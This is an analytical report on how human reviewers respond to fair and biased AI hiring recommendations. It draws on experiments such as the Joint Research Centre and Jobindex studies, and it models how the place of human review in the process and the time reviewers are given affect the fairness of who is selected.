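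Participants' opinions of the tool affected how far they followed it, though less than they might have believed. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for well-paid jobs when it severely favoured non-White candidates than when it gave no advice. People who said the recommendations were unimportant to them shifted by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the usual stereotypes, with White candidates in the well-paid jobs and non-White candidates in the low-paid ones, but by 49.3% when the bias went against those stereotypes. Perhaps sceptical people recognise the kind of bias they have heard about and miss an unfamiliar one. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so that explanation is a hypothesis for further work. The results do suggest that a recruiter who says "I don't pay much attention to the score" may be wrong.

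### Twelve pairs of real applicants

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a Joint Research Centre study of 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, which used real applicants and real money. The 706 human resources professionals chose whom to hire, and the 705 bankers chose whom to lend to.

The applicants were 528 members of the public (coincidentally the same number as in the American experiment). For the hiring part, they spent five minutes adding up sets of four small numbers, and on average got 61 sums right. The HR professionals then chose one person from each of 12 pairs. They knew each applicant's gender, age group, nationality, education, income and "interview score", which came from a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. The applicants in most pairs differed in either gender or nationality.

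Recruiters and bankers earned more when they chose better applicants. A recruiter earned four points for every sum her hire had got right, minus a 100-point wage that went to the applicant, and 100 points were worth €4.30. A recruiter whose hire had got 60 sums right therefore made 140 points, or about €6. Bankers were paid in a similar way, except that their income depended on how much of a loan the applicant had chosen to repay.

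The researchers randomly assigned 235 HR professionals to work without AI, 235 to use a fair tool and 236 to use a discriminatory one. The researchers trained both tools on the applicants' actual results, but only the discriminatory tool used gender and nationality in its predictions. In hiring, it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. Each tool graded applicants overall and on every characteristic it used, on a five-step scale from two minuses to two pluses.

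The researchers told participants whether their tool took gender and nationality into account, warned those with the discriminatory version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told everyone they could disregard the grades. Before participants made any choices, the researchers also asked them which characteristics mattered to them and showed them a table of their answers.

### How often the professionals followed the advice

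Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, across HR and banking combined. With two applicants to choose from, a coin toss would have agreed with the tool 50% of the time, so the advice moved choices by about five percentage points.

The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would follow the fair tool more often, but this did not happen. The overseers "largely ignored AI advice", according to a summary by the EU Policy Lab (2024). EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the announcement from the unit that ran the study, says that overseers are just as likely to follow advice from a fair AI as from an unfair one, which a reader could easily take to mean that people obeyed both.

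For hiring alone, the report gives figures on how well the chosen applicants performed.

| HR professionals with | Correct sums, applicants they chose | Correct sums, applicants the tool preferred |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59.1 | – |
| Fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Discriminatory AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |

On their own, the recruiters did no better than chance, and having a tool did not help them. They would have earned more by following its recommendations, especially with the discriminatory version. That comparison probably overstates how well both tools performed, because the researchers trained them on the same 528 people the tools then graded. The recruiters also had little financial incentive to follow the tools. Ignoring the discriminatory one cost a recruiter about 84 cents on average, and ignoring the fair one cost about 22 cents. The recruiters also got no feedback after each choice on how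 well they had done.

HR professionals nevertheless thought they had relied on the tool. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated their reliance at 2.9 in Germany and 2.8 in Italy, somewhat higher than the bankers did. Gaudeul and colleagues found no connection between these ratings and how often people had followed the advice. Users rated the discriminatory tool as no less fair than the fair one, although the researchers had told them what it did. This form of disclosure had no visible effect on opinions or behaviour.

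### Effects by gender and nationality

Without AI, the HR and banking professionals together chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. When the two groups were analysed separately, the HR professionals favoured women and the bankers did not discriminate by gender. Yet 51% of all participants had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants, and this stated preference was more pronounced in HR, so people's account of their own preferences was a poor guide to whom they picked.

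The Centre reports the tools' effects on discrimination only for the two sectors combined. With the fair tool, the preference for women disappeared. With the discriminatory tool, which favoured men, choices also moved towards men, but the Centre's publications differ on how far. According to the report's main analysis, discrimination against men fell, but according to its summary and the conference version of the study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the tool introduced a bias against women. The shift was clearest among male professionals, who favoured women when deciding alone and men when they had the discriminatory tool.

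The results for nationality were different. Professionals without AI tended to prefer applicants from their own country. The discriminatory tool made them less likely to choose Italians, even though it gave nationality much less weight than gender. The fair tool, which ignored nationality, did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians. The report is inconsistent about whether Germans or Italians responded more strongly to the discriminatory tool, so it would be unwise to rely on that comparison.

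A tool's bias can therefore affect reviewers' decisions even when they mostly ignore the tool. The reviewers chose the applicant with the better grade only slightly more often than chance, but their hiring decisions still reflected the tool's bias.

### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants for an hour each, and seven of those interviewed later joined group workshops. All had volunteered, and they came from both HR and banking, so their views are more useful as possible explanations than as evidence of what recruiters generally think.

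The recruiters liked AI for processing data but were more hesitant to let it guide decisions. Many thought they could judge an individual case better than a tool could, especially from an interview, which they doubted software could grade. They also said that a candidate's characteristics have to be weighed together, and several wanted a full CV or more background before deciding. These views fit how rarely they followed the AI's recommendations, but their confidence in their own judgement looks misplaced, since they did no better than chance in the experiment.

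On discrimination, participants tended to defer to their employers. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it reflected company strategy. One banker thought it understandable, statistically, to use nationality and gender, and asked whose perspective one was supposed to take: "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, particularly by AI.

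Those answers affect how far the 55% applies to real work. The tool in the experiment belonged to researchers, who had told everyone they could ignore it, whereas a tool at work comes from the employer. If recruiters see their job as carrying out the employer's wishes, they will probably follow such a tool more often than the participants followed theirs.

Participants also complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. The bankers felt this most, perhaps because a loan either gets repaid or doesn't, which gives them a result to learn from. It can take much longer to tell whether a new employee was a good choice.

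### From the follow share to the people selected

A simple formula shows what different rates of following would do to a group of applicants. Suppose that reviewers follow the tool in a share *f* of cases and decide for themselves in the rest. Let *a* be the favoured group's share of selections if the tool alone decided, and *h* its share if the reviewer alone decided. The group's actual share is then

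*f* · *a* + (1 − *f*) · *h*.

Suppose two groups of applicants are equally large and equally good. A biased tool would give one group 90% of the places (*a* = 0.9), while an unbiased reviewer deciding alone would give it 50% (*h* = 0.5). If she follows the tool in 80% of cases and decides for herself in the rest, the favoured group gets 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82 of the places. Her independent decisions lower that group's share only modestly, from 90% to 82%.

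Suppose a reviewer who would choose 70% of her people from one group on her own (*h* = 0.7) gets a fair tool (*a* = 0.5) and follows it in 30% of cases. The share she chooses from that group is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64, so the tool removes less than a third of her bias.

The two experiments suggest realistic values of *f*. When Wilson and colleagues' tool severely favoured White candidates for well-paid jobs, the share of rounds in which participants chose a White majority rose from 49.3% to 90.4%. We would expect this result if participants had followed the tool in 81% of rounds and otherwise chosen as they did without it. Severe bias in the other direction also gives 81%. For low-paid jobs, the estimates are 74% and 67%. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants chose the better-graded applicant 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, which corresponds to an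 *f* of only about 0.1.

| Share of cases in which the reviewer follows the tool | Biased tool (0.9), unbiased reviewer (0.5) | Fair tool (0.5), biased reviewer (0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.3 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

With two groups of equal size, a selection-rate ratio of 0.8 means the favoured group's share of selections is about 0.56. An unbiased reviewer who follows a biased tool in 10% of cases and a biased reviewer who follows a fair tool in 80% of cases both stay just within that limit. The other four combinations exceed it. No single rate of following the tool keeps selections within the limit in every situation, so an employer needs to know where the bias is before telling recruiters to trust the tool more or less.

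Estimating *f* from an employer's own data requires knowing what its recruiters would do without the tool, and it works only if that differs from what the tool recommends. If both would give 70% of the places to the same group, the result is 70% however often the recruiters follow the tool, so an analyst can't tell from the figures whether they deferred to it or agreed with it.

### What the formula assumes

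The formula treats a reviewer who departs from the advice as if she had never seen it. But a low score may make her read a CV more critically even if she thinks she is ignoring it. In that case *h* moves towards the tool's preference, and the formula understates the tool's influence.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer can choose from the same people as the tool, which is often untrue. In the example vacancy, suppose the 400 applicants come equally from two groups, but 45 of the 50 people above the cut-off belong to the favoured group. The recruiter must put forward 30 of those 50. She has no bias and ignores the scores, so the formula would predict 15 people from each group. But her list includes only five members of the other group, so even if she puts forward all five, the favoured group gets 25 of the 30 places, or 83%. A tool that filters the applicants first can therefore determine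 most of the outcome even if nobody follows its advice.

The riskiest assumption is that the reviewer is equally likely to follow the tool whomever it recommends. Suppose the reviewer with the 70% preference has a fair tool, which recommends each group half the time. She follows it in 50% of the cases where it recommends someone from her preferred group and in only 10% of the others. She still follows it 30% of the time on average, but her preferred group's share is 0.74, compared with 0.64 if she followed it equally often for both groups. This is worse than the 0.70 she would have reached without the tool, because she follows it much more often when it recommends the group she already prefers.

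Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals in their experiment overrode the fair tool to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the discriminatory one more often when its preferences matched their own. The shift among male professionals towards men fits this conclusion, but the evidence is indirect and the size of the effect is uncertain. Selective overriding means that an employer can see a reassuring overall override rate even when the rates for the two groups are very different.

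### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differed in almost every feature, and neither team varied the features separately, so nobody can say how much each one contributed to the gap between 0.8 and 0.1. Some explanations are still more convincing than others.

The difference in candidates probably matters most. In the American experiment, the four serious candidates were equally good by design, so participants had little reason of their own to prefer one, and the recommendation could decide their choice. The European applicants differed in education, age, income and interview score. Professionals who valued interviews could see which applicant had interviewed better, and chose accordingly. The researchers had just asked them to rank these characteristics and shown them the ranking, which must have encouraged them to apply their own criteria.

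The form of the advice also gave reviewers in the European experiment more to disagree with. Their tool showed a separate grade for each characteristic, while the American tool only recommended some people and not others. The bias was also stronger in the American experiment, at least in its severe version, where the tool recommended everyone from one group and nobody from the other. In the European experiment, gender and nationality were two of six characteristics that went into the grade. The strength of the bias can't be the whole explanation, though, because the Americans followed moderately biased advice just as closely.

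The European researchers told participants about the bias and the American researchers did not. This difference explains the results less well than it first seems to, because professionals who knew they had the fair tool ignored it just as much as those who were warned about the biased one.

Pay does not explain the difference well either. Wilson and colleagues paid every participant $8.65, while the European participants earned more if they chose well. Higher stakes might make people think harder, but here following the tool was the more profitable choice. A remaining explanation is that professionals may trust their own judgement more than members of the public do, which the interviews support. The American finding that hiring experience made no difference is evidence against this, though few of those participants can have had much experience. Time pressure may also have contributed, since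 the American participants had to review five résumés in four minutes. Reviewers' effort and the quality of the tool also affect how closely people check its advice.

The American experiment more closely resembles the work of a recruiter who has a minute for each CV, sees a plain "recommend" label and has many similar applicants. The European experiment is closer to the work of a recruiter who is filling a specialist post, has firm ideas about what the job needs and sees detailed grades. Many employers will have both kinds of vacancy, so the same recruiter could trust recommendations too much for one and dismiss them too readily for the other.

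Wilson and colleagues describe earlier findings on whether people amplify or reduce a tool's bias as inconsistent, citing Peng and colleagues (2022) and Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), among others. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's experiment, 260 participants judged 520 scenarios in which the tool favoured German or Turkish candidates, and they relied on it less once they noticed that it was biased. The European professionals did not rely on the tool less when told about a bias, perhaps because they already relied on it so little. More recently, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters on a working recruitment platform produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's own.

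### Can accurate advice make a biased reviewer worse?

T. A. Khan, an economist at Queen's University, argued in a 2023 paper that a fair and accurate tool can do harm when reviewers are biased. Someone who wants to discriminate precisely has to know how good the candidates are, and an accurate tool supplies that information. Most discussions of biased reviewers assume that such a tool can only help.

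Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate the argument with two applicants for one job. The woman would produce work of quality 7 and the man work of quality 6, so a fair employer would hire her. The reviewer dislikes hiring women and will hire the woman only if she is at least two points better. He sees the accurate scores from a tool, 7 and 6, and hires the man because the woman is only one point better.

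Without the tool, he has to make rough estimates. He may judge the woman to be an 8 and the man a 5. That three-point lead is enough to overcome his prejudice, so he hires her because of his error. With the tool's accurate scores, he would have applied his bias consistently and rejected her, even though the scores were fair to both applicants.

Errors can also hurt the woman, so the argument does not hold for every applicant. Suppose that the reviewer, working alone, overestimates a woman's lead by two points half the time and underestimates it by two points the other half. A woman who is one point better seems either three points better or one point worse, so he hires her half the time, but with an accurate tool he never does. A woman who is three points better seems either five points or one point better, so he also hires her half the time, but with an accurate tool he always does. Accuracy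 harms the women whose lead is smaller than his prejudice and helps those whose lead is larger. When most candidates are close together, as they often are near the top of a shortlist, accuracy may well do more harm than good.

The Joint Research Centre tested for Khan's mechanism, under which professionals' stated preferences for men or women, or for Germans or Italians, should predict their choices more strongly with a tool than without one. These preferences influenced choices to about the same extent with the fair tool, the discriminatory tool and no tool. The same was broadly true of preferences about age, education, income and interviews. The researchers conclude that the result allays the concern.

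That conclusion is too strong. The mechanism requires reviewers to learn from the tool how good each applicant is, and these reviewers hardly did. They followed its advice only slightly more often than chance, and the people they hired with its help were no better at addition than those they hired without it. The test also relies on stated preferences, and stated gender preferences did not predict the professionals' choices without AI. The experiment shows only that a fair tool does not increase discrimination by reviewers who mostly ignore it. A much better test of Khan's argument would study recruiters who take an accurate tool seriously but still make exceptions for candidates they like.

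## Choosing where in the process a person decides

When an employer decides where in the process to place a reviewer, it also decides which files she opens and whether she sees the tool's scores first. She can correct errors only in the files she opens, and seeing a file's score first can influence her opinion of it. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but does not specify the step at which a person must provide it.

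A person can decide at five main points in the process. The table shows what review at each point could achieve in the example vacancy if the reviewer never made a mistake. As before, 50 of the 400 applicants are above the cut-off, and 20 of those 50 are unsuitable. Another 10 applicants are suitable but below the cut-off.

| Placement | Files a person reads | Wrongly recommended candidates within reach | Missed candidates within reach |
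|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the shortlist | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Reading every file with the score shown | 400 | 20 | 10 |
| Judging every file first, then seeing the score | 400, some of them twice | 20 | 10 |
| Searching all applications after seeing the shortlist | 50, plus those she finds | 20 | Depends on the search |
| Approving the shortlist and reading 70 random files from below the cut-off | 120 | 20 | 2 on average |

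### Approving the shortlist

The recruiter reads the 50 applications above the cut-off, removes the people she considers unsuitable and passes on the rest. Placing the decision here takes the least work, but all 10 missed candidates stay rejected.

Approval can also turn into mere confirmation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence in public-sector systems, where the software shows its assessment and an official validates or changes it without ever having to state their own view. RisCanvi, for example, estimates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagreed with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the people it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. One would expect more objections to a tool with so many false alarms, but the low rate doesn't prove that officials deferred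 to it, since most of its other ratings may have been right.

An employer can keep the person's decision at this stage and change who gets onto the shortlist. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested shortlists with fixed shares of women and men. They asked more than 4,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to pick four of eight fictional candidates to recommend to a friend. The profiles were similar in quality, and the researchers randomly gave them male or female names.

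When half of the candidates were women, participants showed no significant gender bias in 10 of the 14 occupations. These included plumbers and orthopaedic surgeons, although women make up only about 4% and 5% of those occupations. Bias remained in the other four, where women received 60% of the places for obstetrician-gynaecologists, 58% for nannies, 47% for urologists and 45% for dermatologists. No mix of candidates removed the preference for women as nannies or obstetrician-gynaecologists. The bias appeared in participants' lower picks, while their first choices showed no significant bias in any occupation.

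The participants weren't recruiters and the experiment used no real AI system, so it provides little evidence about how people respond to a score. But it suggests that a balanced shortlist often leads to balanced choices. In the version of the example vacancy where 45 of the 50 people above the cut-off belong to one group, an equal split would mean replacing 20 of those 45 with people from the other group who fell below the cut-off. Whether those 20 are suitable depends on how well the tool ranks people within their group.

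### Reading every file with the score shown

Reading all 400 files takes eight times as much work as reading the shortlist, so this placement is realistic mainly for vacancies with few applicants. But it means that a person reads every application and could catch any error.

The main risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment, not about hiring, in which people estimated a quantity using background information and also saw a high or low number. When they saw the number before the information, their estimates moved on average about 51% of the way from that number to the true value. When they saw it afterwards, their estimates moved 68% of the way. A recruiter who sees a score of 35 before opening the CV is in the first situation, where estimates stayed closer to the number.

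This problem is worse in the example because 340 of the 350 people below the cut-off are unsuitable. A recruiter who assumes that every low score is correct will be right 97% of the time. After reading a hundred of these files, she has good reason to skim the rest, which will include some of the 10 suitable candidates. The employer then pays for her to read 400 files but gets little more than a review of the shortlist.

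Showing reviewers the AI's score can also help. In a field experiment by Mallory Avery of Monash University and colleagues, evaluators without AI scores rated female applicants lower than male applicants, and showing evaluators the scores closed the gap. The researchers calculate that the tool would have had to be substantially biased against women to produce less gender diversity than hiring without AI. Showing the score is therefore reasonable when an employer has evidence that its reviewers are more biased than its tool, but few employers will have checked this.

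### Judging first and seeing the score afterwards

In this arrangement, the recruiter reads the file and records her own judgement before seeing the score. This takes at least as long as reading with the score shown, because she can't use the score to decide which files to skim.

Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, tested when to show people a ranking of applicants in a hiring task. Their 122 participants, mostly students, played the role of someone hiring sales managers. In each of five rounds, they could listen to six applicants introduce themselves for about a minute each, and then chose one. One group had no help. Another saw a ranking before listening. A third chose first, then saw the ranking and could change their minds.

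The three groups did not differ significantly in the quality of their choices or in the time they took. In the last round, people who judged first took 274 seconds on average and people who saw the ranking first took 260. Those who judged first were more satisfied with their decisions and gained more confidence in their ability to select staff. However, the ranking was always right, so nobody had a wrong recommendation to catch, and the task was so easy that by the fourth round almost everyone chose one of the best applicants. The ranking also matched 84% of the first choices in the group that judged first, which may be why those participants were more satisfied.

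Better evidence on wrong advice comes from outside hiring. Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three invented crimes and rate the probability of each defendant's guilt as high, medium or low. Half saw an AI's assessment before judging and half saw it afterwards. The AI was right in the first two cases and wrong in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged first were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the AI's assessment first.

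The advantage did not last once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their answer. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, which was not significantly different from the other group's 34.2% at the same step. Of the 74 who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 settled on "medium". Similarly, a recruiter might move a strong candidate to the "maybe" pile after seeing a low score.

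A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, three of them with wrong advice, gave the same pattern. Participants who had not yet seen any advice rated the guilt of defendants with favourable evidence at 18 out of 100, while those who had seen the wrong advice rated it at 28. After both groups had seen the AI's assessment, 31.3% of those who judged first and 29.5% of those who saw the advice first got all three of these cases right. In the first experiment, people who judged first did worse when the AI was right. Only 35.1% of them got both of those cases right, compared with 63.2% of people who saw the advice first. The larger second experiment did not reproduce this difference.

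Other research is more encouraging about final decisions. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) on pre-trial risk, where people were most accurate when they gave a forecast both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In another experiment, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), people choosing replacements for ingredients in a meal followed wrong advice less often if they had decided first, though it still influenced them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that even pathology experts who had already made their own estimate moved about halfway towards the AI's, and that the effect was stronger under time pressure.

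An employer that asks recruiters to judge a candidate before seeing the software's score should save that judgement before showing the score. If a recruiter can later change it without leaving a record, the employer may unknowingly lose most of the benefit of asking for it first.

### Using a second person to settle disagreements

The first judgement can also stand unrevised, with someone else deciding when it conflicts with the tool's. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examined a procedure in which a person and an AI judge the same case independently. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's advice breaks the tie.

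Suppose each person is right with probability *p* and the tool with probability *t*, and that their errors are independent. The procedure reaches the right answer if the first person and the tool are both right, or if just one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one:

*p* · *t* + *p* · (1 − *t*) · *p* + (1 − *p*) · *t* · *p*.

If people are right 70% of the time and the tool 80%, this gives an accuracy of 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%. If the same person instead judges first, sees the advice and then decides alone, the result depends on how well she tells good advice from bad. Across ten sets of data, Berger and colleagues found that people whose first judgement was wrong adopted the AI's correct answer only 34% of the time, while those who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 80% of the time. At those rates she would be right about 75% of the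 time, which is worse than the tool alone.

The measured advantage was smaller than in this calculation. Berger and colleagues tested the procedure by recombining more than 41,000 existing judgements on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest, rather than by running it live. The procedure beat ordinary advice in all ten sets of judgements, by 4.45 percentage points overall. One reason the gain was smaller is that people and AI often fail on the same cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the first only 47% of the time, compared with the 70% that independent errors would give in the example.

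The procedure is a bad choice when the AI is often wrong. In cases where the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person too often confirmed the error. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. None of the data concerned hiring, where it is also much harder to establish who was right, so an employer with an untested recruiting tool can't assume the same gain.

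Two people had to judge 22% to 49% of the cases, depending on the data. That would mean about 11 to 25 extra readings for the 50 people on the shortlist, or 88 to 196 for all 400 applicants. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most experienced people as tie-breakers, so that they spend time only on disputed cases.

Hiding the scores on a shortlist gives the recruiter less independence than it seems to. She knows the tool recommended everyone on it, so she has seen its advice before she opens the first file.

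### Searching after seeing the recommendations

A recruiter can also review the tool's list and then search for more candidates herself. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a recruitment firm whose recruiters check a ranked list from the firm's matching tool, then add people from other sources before contacting anyone.

The largest study of this placement comes from Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal, which also works as a recruitment agency. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, by Mesut Kaya of Jobindex and Toine Bogers, analyses 58,765 jobs that Jobindex recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, a recruiter looks for suitable people in a database of more than 180,000 CVs and usually contacts around 20 of them about the vacancy. The software first offers a list of 100 recommended candidates. Recruiters consulted the list for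 37,070 jobs and then searched the database for more people. For the other 21,695 jobs, they searched without consulting the list.

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance with the selection-rate ratio, here the share of available women whom recruiters contacted divided by the share of available men whom they contacted. To judge the tool alone, they took its highest-ranked candidates for each job, using the same number of candidates as the recruiter contacted. The table gives averages over the 27 months.

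| Candidates | Ratio of women to men |
|---|---|
| The tool's top picks alone | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted by recruiters who consulted the list, in total | 0.854 |
| – of these, taken from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Women were under-represented in every group, most of all in the tool's own picks. Recruiters who worked through the tool's list chose a more balanced group than its ranking would have given them, but a less balanced one than recruiters found by searching alone. When the recruiters with the list then searched for themselves, they found the most balanced group. Their total of 0.854 is much closer to the figure for those searches than to the 0.791 for their choices from the list, which suggests that most of the people they contacted came from their own searches.

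Among recruiters who skipped the list, balance improved as the process went on. The ratio rose from 0.687 for the CVs that appeared on their screens to 0.693 for those they opened and 0.813 for the people they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute this to the greater scrutiny candidates received at each stage. Differences between recruiters accounted for only 2.7% of the variation.

### How far the Danish result goes

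The comparison between 0.813 and 0.854 is weaker than one would expect from the number of jobs, because recruiters chose when to use the tool, often based on how difficult a job seemed and on its industry. The tool's top picks had a ratio of 0.710 in the jobs where recruiters consulted the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in the jobs where they skipped it. A gap of about 0.03 therefore existed before any recruiter acted, and the gap between the two groups of recruiters is only 0.041. Much of the apparent benefit of consulting the list could come from the kinds of jobs involved.

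The gap between 0.791 and 0.876 doesn't have this problem, because both figures come from the same jobs. It is good evidence that searching added balance to what recruiters took from the list. It can't confirm Kaya and Bogers's suggestion that seeing the list improved recruiters' searches, because nobody knows how the same recruiters would have searched for the same jobs without the list.

Jobindex also hides names, photos, dates of birth and gender from its recruiters. Where recruiters can see these details, having a person decide at the same point in the process might produce less balance. The researchers inferred many candidates' gender from their first names, but the trends were the same when they used only candidates who had stated their gender.

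The ratio measures parity between women and men, not whether recruiters found good candidates. The overall ratio compares the people contacted with everyone in the database, whatever their occupation, so if many of the vacancies are for electricians, a ratio below 1 may partly reflect who has trained as an electrician. The ratios for individual occupations vary widely. For childcare jobs the ratio was 0.73, although 64% of the candidates were women, and for executive and board positions it was 1.39, although 75% of the candidates were men.

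Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers eventually hired. The closest measure of quality is how many of the contacted people replied that they were interested, which had almost no correlation with the gender ratio (0.067). Better gender balance therefore did not come with fewer positive replies, but a positive reply doesn't show that a candidate can do the job.

In the example vacancy, the equivalent would be a search function that covers all 400 applications. After reading the shortlist, the recruiter might search for a licence the job requires and open the files below the cut-off that mention it. She could find several of the missed candidates by opening perhaps 30 or 40 extra files. How many she finds depends on why the tool missed them. A recruiter who knows the trade can search for an unusual job title that the tool failed to recognise, but if the parser dropped a foreign diploma from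 the record, a search of that record will miss it too. She will also tend to find the kind of person she already had in mind.

### Reading a random sample from below the cut-off

A random sample doesn't depend on anyone guessing where the errors are. Suppose the recruiter reads 70 of the 350 applications below the cut-off, chosen at random. That is one in five, so on average she finds 2 of the 10 missed candidates, if she recognises every suitable candidate whose application she reads.

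She may find none. The chance that the first missed candidate is outside the sample is 280 in 350. If the first is outside, the chance for the second is 279 in 349, and so on for all ten. Multiplying the ten fractions gives about 0.10, so she has about a 90% chance of finding at least one. With a sample of 35, that chance falls to about two-thirds.

The sample also lets the employer estimate how many suitable people the tool misses. Finding two in 70 files suggests about 10 among 350. A single sample gives only a rough estimate. If the tool had missed 10 candidates, the recruiter would find four or more of them about 12% of the time, and the employer would then estimate the total at 20 or higher. Finding nobody doesn't prove that the tool works well, because a sample of 70 would contain none of 13 missed candidates about one time in 20. Combining samples from several similar vacancies gives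 a much steadier estimate.

Reviewing the sample rescues few people by itself. Eight of the 10 missed candidates remain rejected, and nobody reads the applications of 280 people, so the employer is supervising the tool rather than having a person decide each case. In a vacancy ten times as large, with 100 missed candidates among 3,500 rejected applications, a sample of 70 would still include two of them on average. For the same work, the employer would learn about as much about the tool's error rate but would rescue only 2% of the missed candidates instead of 20%.

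The recruiter can find more wrongly rejected candidates if she learns why the tool rejected the ones she has already found. If both hold foreign diplomas that the parser dropped, she can open every file below the cut-off with an empty diploma field and may find most of the others. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment AI, recommends that software treat missing information as unknown rather than as a mark against the candidate, and a tool that did so would make these files easy to list. Reading them turns up more errors than reading files at random, but she can't use the result to estimate the total number of errors, because she chose files where she expected to find them.

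The recruiter's review helps the applicants only if she reads the sample early enough and has permission to add people to the interview list. If she reads it a month after the rejection emails go out, the employer still learns something about its tool, but the two people she finds will probably have taken other jobs.

### Combining the placements

If a recruiter knows that a file comes from below the cut-off, the tool's rejection may influence how she reads it. The employer can avoid this by mixing the 70 sampled files with the 50 from the shortlist, in random order and without scores. The recruiter then judges all 120 applications without knowing which ones the tool recommended, and the software saves each judgement before showing her the score.

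If the recruiter made no mistakes, she would disagree with the tool about 22 people: the 20 candidates it wrongly recommended and, on average, 2 it missed. A colleague who hasn't seen the scores could then read those 22 files, which brings the total to 142 readings, a little over a third of the work of reading all 400 applications once. A real recruiter would also sometimes disagree with the tool when it was right, so the colleague would have more to read. After that, someone can search below the cut-off for other applicants who share whatever the missed candidates have in common.

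None of these experiments tested this combination on recruiters, but each part addresses a weakness that appeared in at least one of them or that follows from the arithmetic. The combination is worth the effort mainly when a vacancy attracts many applicants. With 40 applicants, the employer can remove the cut-off and have the recruiter judge every file before she sees a score. An employer with 400 applicants and time to read only 50 files could still take 10 of those 50 from below the cut-off, but it would have to leave 10 shortlisted files unread, and the sample would have only about a one in four chance of including a missed candidate.

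## Giving reviewers enough time

Reading files takes hours at any stage of the hiring process. Suppose a recruiter needs three minutes to read an application, compare it with the job's requirements and record a decision. In the example vacancy, she would need 2.5 hours for the 50-person shortlist and another 3.5 hours to check a random sample of 70 files from below the cut-off to learn whom the tool misses. Reading all 400 applications would take 20 hours.

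A recruiter who doesn't have enough time can end up just confirming the AI's recommendations instead of reviewing them, without anybody intending it. Accepting a recommendation takes one click, while rejecting it means finding a reason in the file and perhaps defending it to the hiring manager. With 20 seconds for each file, she can check one or two facts and has to trust the score for the rest.

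### How many applications arrive

*The application explosion* (Tyler, 2026) reports figures on UK graduate jobs from the Institute of Student Employers, an employers' body. Its members received an average of 140 applications per graduate vacancy in 2025, up 14% in a year and the most since its records began in 1991. Two decades ago the average was 38. Retail and tourism employers received 290 applications per vacancy, while legal employers received 69. About a fifth of employers saw the number fall.

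Most other figures come from companies that sell recruiting software. These vendors have detailed data on their customers, but their customers aren't a cross-section of employers, and the vendors benefit if employers feel overwhelmed. In Perry's *EMEA Recruiter Productivity*, the vendor Ashby reports that its customers in Europe, the Middle East and Africa receive 170 applications per hire for business roles and 254 for technical ones. The overall number doubled between early 2021 and 2026. Perry's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) gives Ashby's worldwide average as 291, while *The Hire Standard* (2026), from its competitor Greenhouse, gives 194 for the United States.

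These averages are higher than the number of applications a typical vacancy attracts, because a few popular jobs pull them up. Metaview, another vendor, found a mean of about 181 applications per job in both 2025 and 2026, but the median was 26 for jobs opened in 2025 and 45 for those opened in 2026. The software company Workday reports a median of 69 applicants per filled role, up from 58 a year earlier, according to Past the Bots' *69 Applicants per Filled Role (and the AI Application Flood)* (2026), an article on a site for job seekers.

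At three minutes each, 45 applications take two and a quarter hours to read and 69 take about three and a half. A recruiter could therefore read every application for a typical vacancy in roughly the time the example shortlist takes. The job in the example, with 400 applicants, is unusually popular.

### What AI-written applications add

Applicants now use AI to write CVs and cover letters and to apply for more jobs. In Workday's report, 84% of job seekers said they had used AI tools in their search. Applications through LinkedIn rose by more than 45% in a year, partly because of such tools, according to Fortune (2025). The increase per applicant is smaller. LinkedIn's chief executive says job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic (Burleigh, 2026).

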